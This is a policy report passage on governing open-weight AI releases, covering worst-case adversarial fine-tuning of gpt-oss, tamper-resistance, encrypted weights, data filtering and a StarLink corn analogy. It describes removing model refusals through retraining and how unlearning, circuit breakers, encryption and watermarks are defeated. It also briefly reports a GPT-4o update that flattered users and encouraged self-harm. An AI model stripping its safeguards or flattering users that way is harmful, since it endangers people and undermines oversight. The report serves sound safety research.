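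Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model. But voluntary restraint protects the public only as long as every capable group takes part. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had still kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

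Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered such doubts by saying that people who later build far more powerful AI will need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This is a stronger defence of the delay than saying it prevented harm. No serious misuse came to light, so nobody can tell whether the delay prevented harm or there was little to prevent.

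### The worst-case versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The larger model fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator, so many more people can run it than can run Kimi K3. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models, so testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused a request. They then trained one version to be as capable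 as possible in biology and another in hacking. They did not release either.

OpenAI compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The tests used questions with expert scores for comparison:

| Biology test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
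| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The biology version was one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. On a separate set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

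Training helped much less with hacking. On professional-level puzzles, the specialised version scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the specialised version would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably couldn't. No model completed an attack without help in any of the five simulated networks.

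OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version had reached High. OpenAI also tracks a third risk, self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It did not train a worst-case version for this risk because gpt-oss was far from the threshold.

### An outside review with a secret pass mark

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The review improved the evidence by prompting OpenAI to add, for example, the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have found online.

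METR (2025) says that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

METR also asked what scores would count as High. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. METR thought the verdict might therefore depend heavily on the fourth, the test with published protocols. One reviewer recommended dropping that test from the threshold because it covers real laboratory work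 imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something that the other tests missed.

Keeping the test was reasonable, but outsiders can't judge how close gpt-oss came to failing. A licensing authority would have to set the pass mark itself, or at least see it before the developer ran the tests.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Reviewers would then have less reason to fear losing access next time if they wrote an unflattering report.

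### What a failed attack shows

If the worst-case biology version had passed the threshold, OpenAI would have known that publication was dangerous. Its failure to pass is weaker evidence that publication was safe, because it shows only that one skilled team, with good methods and a large budget, could not make gpt-oss-120b reach High in the summer of 2025. Most attackers at that time would have done worse.

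Later attackers may do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. A better tool can therefore make the same weights more dangerous, and people will keep building tools as long as copies exist.

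The assumed attacker may also be too weak. METR notes that the test leaves out anyone with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to build on. The gap in resources isn't very large. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to that, but the attacker in the test could already spend several million dollars. The attacker mainly lacks expertise, which is becoming more common.

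Such tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying, "They cannot show that it is safe." The paper recommends that developers describe the attacker before testing, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. For published weights, time is the hardest of the six to specify because an attacker can keep the file for decades.

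Despite these gaps, OpenAI did more than its competitors. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They counted more than three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face.

### Comparison with models already available

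OpenAI also considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning how much it would add to what people could already do. If a new model only gives attackers what they can already get from an existing one, publishing it adds little risk, even if both are dangerous.

Wallace and colleagues compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. The gpt-oss version was generally the most capable in biology, but at least one of the others came close on most tests. The team had not given the other models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier.

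OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally better than that model, by about three to five points on average in one set of tests. After other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI added them to the comparison. Both were competitive with the worst-case version. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

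Critics worry that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small permitted steps can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40, a score of 60 is dangerous, and a regulator allows any open model that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing one. Four permitted releases can then raise the best score to 60 without any developer breaking the rule.

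Wallace and colleagues accept this objection and reply that developers must also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what else exists. In the example, the regulator would add a fixed limit just below 60 and refuse the fourth release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, similarly recommends that developers periodically check how much successive releases have raised the total risk.

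A fixed limit overcomes the objection only if it binds every developer whose models could reach it. If a developer abroad publishes a model that scores 65, refusing a domestic model that scores 60 prevents little harm and gives up the domestic model's benefits. The marginal comparison is the right measure for that decision. A regulator should therefore use both measures and negotiate the fixed limit with other governments.

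Models with equal scores can also differ in risk. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are much larger than gpt-oss-120b and need several accelerators, so gpt-oss gave similar abilities to people with less hardware. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use and retraining as factors their scores leave out.

The comparison with o3 also needs care, because OpenAI could watch o3's users and close their accounts but can do neither with gpt-oss. Z.ai and Concordia AI argue in their framework that, for this reason, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. OpenAI applied the same definition of High to gpt-oss and o3.

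### What proposals for open release ask for as proof

Several proposals would make such tests a condition of publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025, makes openness depend on demonstrated safety. Three proposals from 2026 are more specific about the evidence they would require.

Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning could have open weights and anonymous users. Systems for research and development would require more identification from users as the systems became more capable, and some could still have open weights. The most capable systems would stay hosted, with access only for vetted organisations. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, purpose and safety record, and the consequences of failure in its field. Each system would fall into the highest tier that any of these factors indicated.

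To keep a system in a lower tier, its developer would have to show that the system had passed tests for dangerous abilities and that its safeguards survived hostile retraining. Until then, the system could go into the next tier up. The developer should bear the burden of proof because an open release can't be undone. But if no large model's safeguards can survive determined retraining, the second requirement would keep harmless models out of the lower tiers too. A developer should also be able to qualify for a lower tier by showing, as OpenAI tried to, that the model isn't dangerous even without its safeguards.

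The framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI lets a developer gather evidence before deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In the green zone, the developer may publish them because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously retrained versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for instance by hosting it while evaluating whether to publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The evidence includes attempts to tamper with the model, audits by people with full access to the weights, and comparisons with existing tools. The most capable models need the most testing, and a developer must repeat the relevant tests after a material change in training, tools or release method.

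The framework's example of a cautious release is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group could use it online, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer can follow such a sequence. The decision to publish the weights is less reassuring, because Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 completed exploits almost as often as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Either Z.ai's evaluations missed this ability or the company considered it acceptable, and the framework's brief account of the release doesn't include the scores needed to tell which.

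Casper and colleagues suggest a different trial, in which the developer lets customers retrain the model on the developer's machines before publishing the weights. The developer could then see what people try to turn the model into. The researchers expect malicious users to have little reason to disguise their training data, because the developer would allow almost anything in order to learn from it. That seems optimistic, because a criminal would still leave evidence with a company that could go to the police, and could avoid that by waiting for the weights to be published.

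### How long must a hosted trial last?

A hosted trial can reveal faults that private tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version.

There is no standard length for such a trial. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The illustrative calculation gives a rough way to choose. A model that starts with a 10% chance of being harmful has to get down to about 3.2% before publication pays. A clean trial achieves this if it had a 70% chance of exposing a harmful model, because a harmful one would then slip through 30% of the time:

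(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

The time needed depends on how quickly the host would notice trouble.

| Chance each month of exposing a harmful model | Length of clean trial needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 months |
| 20% | 5.4 months |
| 10% | 11.4 months |
| 5% | 23.5 months |

Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing it. That trial would be long enough only if the host had about a 96% chance per month of exposing a harmful model.

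These figures assume that the hosted model would do the same kinds of harm as a published copy. Suppose instead that half of the 10% risk comes from models that become harmful only after somebody retrains them, which the host doesn't allow. However long the trial lasts, it never reveals those models. Even a perfect trial would then leave a risk of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

This is above the limit, so a longer trial can't make up for the missing evidence. The developer also has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that test would catch 60% of the models that become harmful after retraining, two of the original ten percentage points of risk would remain however long the trial ran. A hosted trial could then bring the total down to the limit, but it would take about 15 months if it had a 10% chance each month of exposing the problems it can detect.

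Few developers would wait 15 months voluntarily, because by then competitors would have published better models. A long trial also gives thieves more time to steal the weights and careless insiders more time to leak them. Stability AI began by hosting Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. An authority that wants long trials would have to impose them on all the leading developers and require good security throughout. It could shorten the trials by improving the monitoring. For example, it could pay outside experts to attack the hosted model and let them retrain it on the developer's machines.

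## Technical attempts to keep control of downloaded weights

Hosted trials and hostile retraining can only inform the decision to publish a model's weights. Some engineers are trying to make that decision less final by changing the weights or the machines that run them. They aim either to keep a way of switching off downloaded copies or to make the copies safe enough that nobody needs to switch them off. An authority can judge either approach by asking what would change in the copies people already hold if it withdrew the model's licence a year after release.

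### Encrypted weights and a key server

A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that the file is useless without a secret key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the owner of an ordinary computer can copy whatever is in its memory.

Protected hardware is meant to prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that most mobile phones contain one, for instance to guard the data that lets the phone recognise its owner's face. Nvidia's newer AI processors have similar protection. As Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explain it, the system works roughly like this:

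1. The developer sends the customer the encrypted weights and an approved software package for running them.
2. The customer starts that software inside the protected part of a suitable machine.
3. The hardware computes a short code from the software, which would come out differently if anyone had altered it. It signs the code in a way that others can trace back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation.
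4. A key server compares the attestation with a list of approved values.
5. If they match, the server sends the key to the protected part of the machine.
6. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model. The hardware protects the weights in the processors' memory and on the links between processors.

The customer can use the model but can't read its weights. Nvidia promotes the design as a way for a developer to keep exclusive control of a model on a customer's premises. An authority could also use it to recall a model. If the authority withdrew the licence, the key server would withhold the key, and the file on the customer's disk would be useless from the next restart. A machine that already had the key could keep running, so the approved software would also need to request permission again at fixed intervals and stop if the server denied it.

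Companies already use this hardware commercially. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary models on customers' premises. The Canadian developer Cohere uses an Intel service to check the attestations for its product Model Vault Encrypted, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. These are closed models for business customers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that, as of November 2026, encryption with keys managed on the processor had not been demonstrated at frontier scale as a safeguard for open release.

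### One plain copy is enough

This kind of recall depends on several organisations. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer defines the approved software, and another supplier has to implement the protection correctly and patch it. Whoever runs the key server keeps the list of approved values. A mistake by any of them could send the key to a machine that leaks the weights. The authority also needs legal power over the key server, which a foreign developer might run abroad.

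A more basic weakness is that engineers designed these environments to resist software attacks. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, they are not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. Cloud companies can compensate by guarding their buildings, but the person running a downloaded model may be the attacker and can work on the machine in private for years.

Anyone who extracts a plain copy of the weights can run it on ordinary hardware that never contacts the key server. Refusing keys would then stop only the customers who had kept to the rules. Even if each customer is very unlikely to leak a copy, the risk grows quickly with the number of customers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking one soon after release. The illustrative calculation then gives these limits:

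| Customers holding an encrypted copy | Chance that at least one leaks a plain copy | Approval pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.2% |

The authority can treat a model with ten customers almost like a hosted one, but if the model has a thousand customers, it should demand the same evidence as for publication.

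Casper and colleagues point out that a model that needs a key is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently. A hospital could still keep its patients' records on its own machines, but researchers couldn't study the weights, and customers could retrain the model only if the approved software let them. Companies that moved to open models after the Fable 5 shutdown so that no government could cut off their access would again depend on models that someone else could switch off.

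### Expiring keys and limits built into hardware

Keys could also expire. Suppose each customer must renew their key every 30 days. To recall the model, the authority orders a stop to renewals. Every encrypted copy then stops working within 30 days, or after 15 days on average if the renewal dates are evenly spread. The authority doesn't need to find the copies or persuade anyone to delete them.

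A short renewal period makes recall faster, but it also means that a broken key server could soon leave every customer without the model. A hospital might therefore ask for a key that lasts a year. With evenly spread renewals, a harmful model would run for an extra six months on average after a recall, which lowers the limit in the illustrative calculation from 14.3% to about 12%. Because this reduction is modest, long keys may be a sensible compromise for customers who need a reliable service.

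Expiry works only if the weights are encrypted and the protected hardware has a clock that its owner can't turn back. An expiry date in an ordinary licence gives the developer grounds to sue but doesn't stop the file from working. A program that checks the date is little better, because anyone with unencrypted weights can run them with a different program.

Casper and colleagues reviewed three related ideas in March 2026:

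- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure machines. The review found it unclear whether this could help with staged release, and expected it to suit only niche uses at best. Smaller developers might not be able to afford the specialised hardware.
- In a split deployment, the developer gives users part of the model and keeps the rest on its own server. Switching off the server would disable every user's part. But a language model has to contact the server for each new piece of text, which makes it slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part.
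- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to prepare requests for it, so it could stop all use by refusing to prepare any more. Existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 100,000 times as many.

A more ambitious proposal is to build chips that run only licensed models. In principle, such chips could also block unmodified copies. But they would have to recognise a forbidden model even after someone has modified it, and people could keep using the millions of chips already sold. Chip makers may also resist. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected kill switches in the company's processors, arguing that they would help hackers and hostile actors.

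None of these methods can be applied to Kimi K3 or gpt-oss now, because plain copies of both are already public.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can watermark a model by making many tiny changes to its weights, or by training it to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. If each customer's copy has a different mark, an investigator can tell whose copy leaked, as with Mistral's Miqu. Fingerprinting traces a derivative to its base model by comparing their weights, so it needs no deliberate mark.

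Neither watermarking nor fingerprinting is reliable yet. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compressing a model or training it further. Most fingerprinting methods assume that a model has a single parent, but many developers now merge several models. Mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and if the test sometimes gave false matches, some innocent developers would be accused.

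Even a perfect watermark would not stop a copy from running, because the watermark is a pattern in the weights, and a computer does the same arithmetic with them whether or not the licence is still valid. After a withdrawal, download sites could use watermarks to find copies that users had uploaded under new names, and a court could use one as evidence against a company that kept selling the model.

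### Training a model to resist retraining

The second aim is to publish weights that stay safe even though copies can run forever. Ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so researchers have looked for safeguards that survive further training.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model's weights so that its safeguards hold. Another 2024 method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing. Researchers also developed "unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

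These methods did worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Inventors often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps in independent tests (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

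Honest users can also remove such safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking in a protected model. A year after release, an authority therefore couldn't count on the safeguards in retrained copies, though they might be intact in the others.

Few developers seem to have tried these methods on their main products. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of training for tamper resistance. The documentation for six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, which has produced better results than tamper-resistance training.

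### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model that never learns dangerous information is harder to turn to harmful use than one trained to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a less strict version sent the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model.

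The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and on one question format they did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

To test tamper resistance, the team trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subjects filtered out of their original training data. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia text affected circuit breaking but not filtering.

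A determined attacker could easily train for more than 10,000 steps. The test took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that training for longer would add little to the cost. They think good training material may be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The need for such expertise might stop a lone amateur, but a government weapons programme would already have the experts.

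Filtering also failed to stop the models from answering well when a prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

The danger of giving a filtered model a search tool depends on what the model adds to the documents it finds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the papers could also read them without a model. But experts search better than novices and understand more of what they find, and a model that lacks the filtered knowledge may have the same limits as a novice. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a regulator can't tell whether a filtered model with a search tool is nearly harmless or nearly as dangerous as an unfiltered one.

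Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tried in its worst-case study of gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better against technical knowledge than against behaviour such as writing abusive text, which requires no rare facts.

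### Finer filters and removable modules

The strongest results of 2026 came from separating dangerous knowledge from the rest more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove the models' knowledge of it while keeping their knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

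The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered model did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile retraining as a leading unlearning method. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned during training, not how much more effort an attacker would need to teach it.

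Filtering keeps the knowledge from legitimate researchers too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GRAM, a method that adds a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of the learning goes into the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

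In one experiment, researchers used GRAM to train a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Without a given module, the model did almost as badly on that module's subject as a model that had never seen the material, and it resisted hostile retraining about as well. In the same test, a model treated with an unlearning method regained nearly all the removed knowledge. When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, GRAM isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did.

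A developer could use GRAM to publish a model's general weights while keeping the modules that hold sensitive knowledge on its own servers for approved laboratories to use. If an authority later withdrew the licence, the developer could switch off the modules for everyone. The published copies would keep running, but they would never have contained that knowledge. The modules would have to stay on the developer's servers, because a laboratory that received a copy could leak it.

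In the July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei of Anthropic named this research as a promising way to make open models safer, though Anthropic helped produce it and had not used it in any of its products. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 560 times that size. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened as they grew, which is encouraging. But a larger model still knew more about the removed subject than a smaller one, and a regulator has to worry about absolute ability. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do a dangerous task. Anthropic says some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

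The American developer Thinking Machines, which publishes open weights, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) investigates how to stop a published model from learning a particular ability, even from new data that appears clean.

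A regulator would also need to verify that a developer had filtered the data. Inspectors could examine the training data and the filter before release. In theory, a developer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it had left out certain material, but Casper and colleagues say such proofs still take far too much computing for a large model.

### Dangers that nobody filtered

Developers have to know before training which subjects are dangerous so they can filter them out or put them in modules. But an authority often withdraws a licence because it has learned something new. If a developer filtered out virology and discovered a year later that the model was good at hacking, the filter would not restrict that ability in copies already in use.

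Hacking is a difficult case for filtering, even when the developer anticipates it. The knowledge that helps a person break into a program also helps its owner repair it, and much of it is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues count this among the open questions. Removing enough of this knowledge to make a model useless to attackers might also make it a poor programmer, which few customers would want.

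In the illustrative calculation, filtering lowers p, the chance that a model is harmful, but it doesn't shorten the ten years for which a harmful published model does damage, so the highest p at which publication is acceptable stays at 3.2%. Suppose that p is 10% without filtering, that developers can foresee 80% of the dangers, and that filtering eliminates 80% of those. Filtering then removes 64% of the risk and lowers p to 3.6%, still slightly above the limit. A hosted trial that revealed no harm could bring p below the limit if it had even a one-in-eight chance of exposing the remaining dangers.

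## StarLink corn: a conditional licence for a product that spread

In 2000, a laboratory found StarLink, a genetically modified corn, in taco shells, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had licensed it only for animal feed and industrial use. The corn had spread beyond the people who accepted the licence's conditions, which has not yet happened with an AI model that a regulator approved on conditions. Nobody could recover all of the corn, but within about five years it had almost disappeared from the grain supply.

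### What the licence required

StarLink plants carried a bacterial gene for Cry9C, a protein that kills certain insect pests. US law treats such a protein as a pesticide, so the developer, Plant Genetic Systems, had to register it with EPA. Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as some food allergens do. EPA couldn't tell whether people would become allergic to it, but found no other danger to people or the environment. It therefore approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, which is known as a split approval. *Starlink Corn* (Bucchini and Goldman, 2002) describes this as the first feed-only registration for a crop of this type.

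EPA's *Notice of Pesticide Registration* (1998), dated 12 May, set these conditions:

- The registration would expire automatically on 30 May 1999.
- Farmers could plant no more than 120,000 acres.
- Farmers had to keep StarLink, and any other corn within 660 feet of it, out of human food.
- The company had to record its sales by county and report them to EPA every year.
- The company was liable if its customers broke the terms.

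The company also had to get growers to sign agreements to respect the feed restriction, according to Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case*, a study for the research institute Resources for the Future.

The expiry date made EPA decide again after one season, and the acreage cap limited the damage from a mistake. But EPA didn't ask for evidence that the most important restriction, keeping the grain out of food, was being followed. To have the expiry date removed, the company had to report on ten subjects, all concerning insects, such as whether pests were becoming resistant to Cry9C. The sales records showed where the seed had gone, but nobody tracked the harvest as Posiva must track its canisters at Onkalo.

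Farmers planted only 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998. In February 1999, the EPA raised the cap to 2.5 million acres, about 21 times the original limit, and required the company to carry out a plan to direct the grain to permitted uses (EPA 1999). Plantings grew to 247,694 acres in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000, still less than half a percent of American corn.

A warning came before the largest planting, in a December 1999 survey of 230 StarLink growers. Two said they had sold the corn for food or export, and another 12.6% didn't know what had happened to it after they sold it. Taylor and Tick cite a press report that the government and the company had some indication of trouble more than six months before the taco shells made the news. EPA nevertheless extended the registration in April 2000.

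### From taco shells to cancellation

On 18 September 2000 the Washington Post reported that a laboratory working for a coalition of campaigners had found StarLink's genetic material in Kraft's taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells four days later, and other food companies soon recalled products too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which polices food on sale, couldn't immediately check the finding because EPA had not required the developer to supply a test for Cry9C when it approved the corn. FDA had to create one with the developer's help.

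Aventis CropScience, which by then owned StarLink, stopped selling seed for the next season on 26 September and asked EPA to cancel the registration on 12 October. According to *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides*, this voluntary agreement was by far the fastest tool the agency had. EPA's acceptance made it illegal to sell or distribute StarLink seed for planting, but did not remove the corn that farmers had already harvested.

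An Aventis manager said some growers hadn't known about the restriction or had forgotten it, and that some had harvested a small field of StarLink together with the rest of their corn. Grain elevators, the depots that buy corn from farmers, routinely mix one farm's crop with another's. The elevator operators and millers had never agreed to any conditions, and they couldn't see which kernels were StarLink.

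The gene had also entered other varieties. In November the Garst Seed Company found Cry9C in a hybrid that wasn't supposed to contain it. Pollen may have drifted between fields. By April 2001, 78 American seed companies had found contamination in their seed. Campaigners found StarLink in Japan, which had not approved it for any use, and South Korea recalled 32,000 pounds of tortillas.

### Buying back the corn

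Under a programme announced on 29 September 2000, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) bought StarLink and the corn grown around it at the local market price plus 25 cents a bushel. Aventis repaid the department. By 27 October, officials said they had traced all but 1.2 million of the crop's 80 million bushels. Some of the traced corn couldn't be recovered because millers had already turned it into food.

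In March 2001 USDA announced that it would spend $15 million to $20 million buying contaminated seed from small companies. Farmers who planted that seed would have produced more Cry9C, even though Aventis had stopped selling StarLink.

Aventis also agreed with 17 states in January 2001 to reimburse farmers and elevators for the cost of testing, sorting and shipping the corn. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* puts the cost of the affair to Aventis at an estimated $500 million. Taco Bell's parent company paid its franchisees $60 million for lost sales, although the recalled shells had been sold in supermarkets and came from a different supplier.

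Aventis tried to solve part of the problem by asking EPA to allow, for four years, the traces of StarLink already in food. It later proposed a limit of 20 parts per billion, also temporary. EPA declined because its scientific advisers couldn't identify a safe level. If EPA had agreed, mills would have had less reason to keep looking for StarLink.

### How the traces faded

The government recommended a cheap test strip that could detect one StarLink kernel among 800. Inspectors tested three samples of 800 kernels from each shipment. If StarLink made up 0.19% of a shipment, the chance of missing it in all 2,400 kernels was

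(1 − 0.0019)²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The main places to test were mills that make corn flour and meal, because wet mills, which make products such as syrup and oil, remove nearly all the protein. More than 400 mills and other grain businesses carried out over four million tests, according to EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008).

| Period | Share of tests that were positive |
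|---|---|
| April and August 2001 | About 9.5% |
| September 2004 to August 2005 | 0.04% |
| October 2005 to September 2006 | 0.01% |

On these figures, the share halved roughly every six months. USDA's last positive result came in April 2005, about four and a half years after the discovery. Some of the late positives were probably false. A government laboratory repeated the strip test on 56 samples that had tested positive in the field, and 42 came out negative. EPA recommended ending routine testing in March 2008, and FDA (2008) withdrew its testing advice the following month.

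StarLink faded because people and animals ate the old grain and new harvests replaced it. But this depended on seed companies checking their stock and farmers removing "volunteer" corn, which grows from grain left in the field. In 2002 another company, ProdiGene, failed to remove volunteers from the previous season's modified corn, which contaminated a soybean crop.

If a product's harm fades after sales stop, stopping sales can be almost as useful to a regulator as a recall. Suppose that in the illustrative calculation the authority can stop sales but cannot recall the product when monitoring detects harm, and the harm then halves every six months. The remaining harm adds the equivalent of about 0.7 harmful years to the 2.0 expected with a complete recall. The authority could then approve the product if the chance that it was harmful was below about 11%, compared with 14% for a securely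 hosted model and 3.2% for a published one.

### Whether StarLink made anyone ill

After the recalls, people began reporting illnesses that they blamed on corn products. *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001), by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, examined reports involving 51 people and judged that 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction. Seventeen of those 28 gave blood, and none of the samples contained detectable levels of the antibodies that cause immediate allergic reactions to Cry9C.

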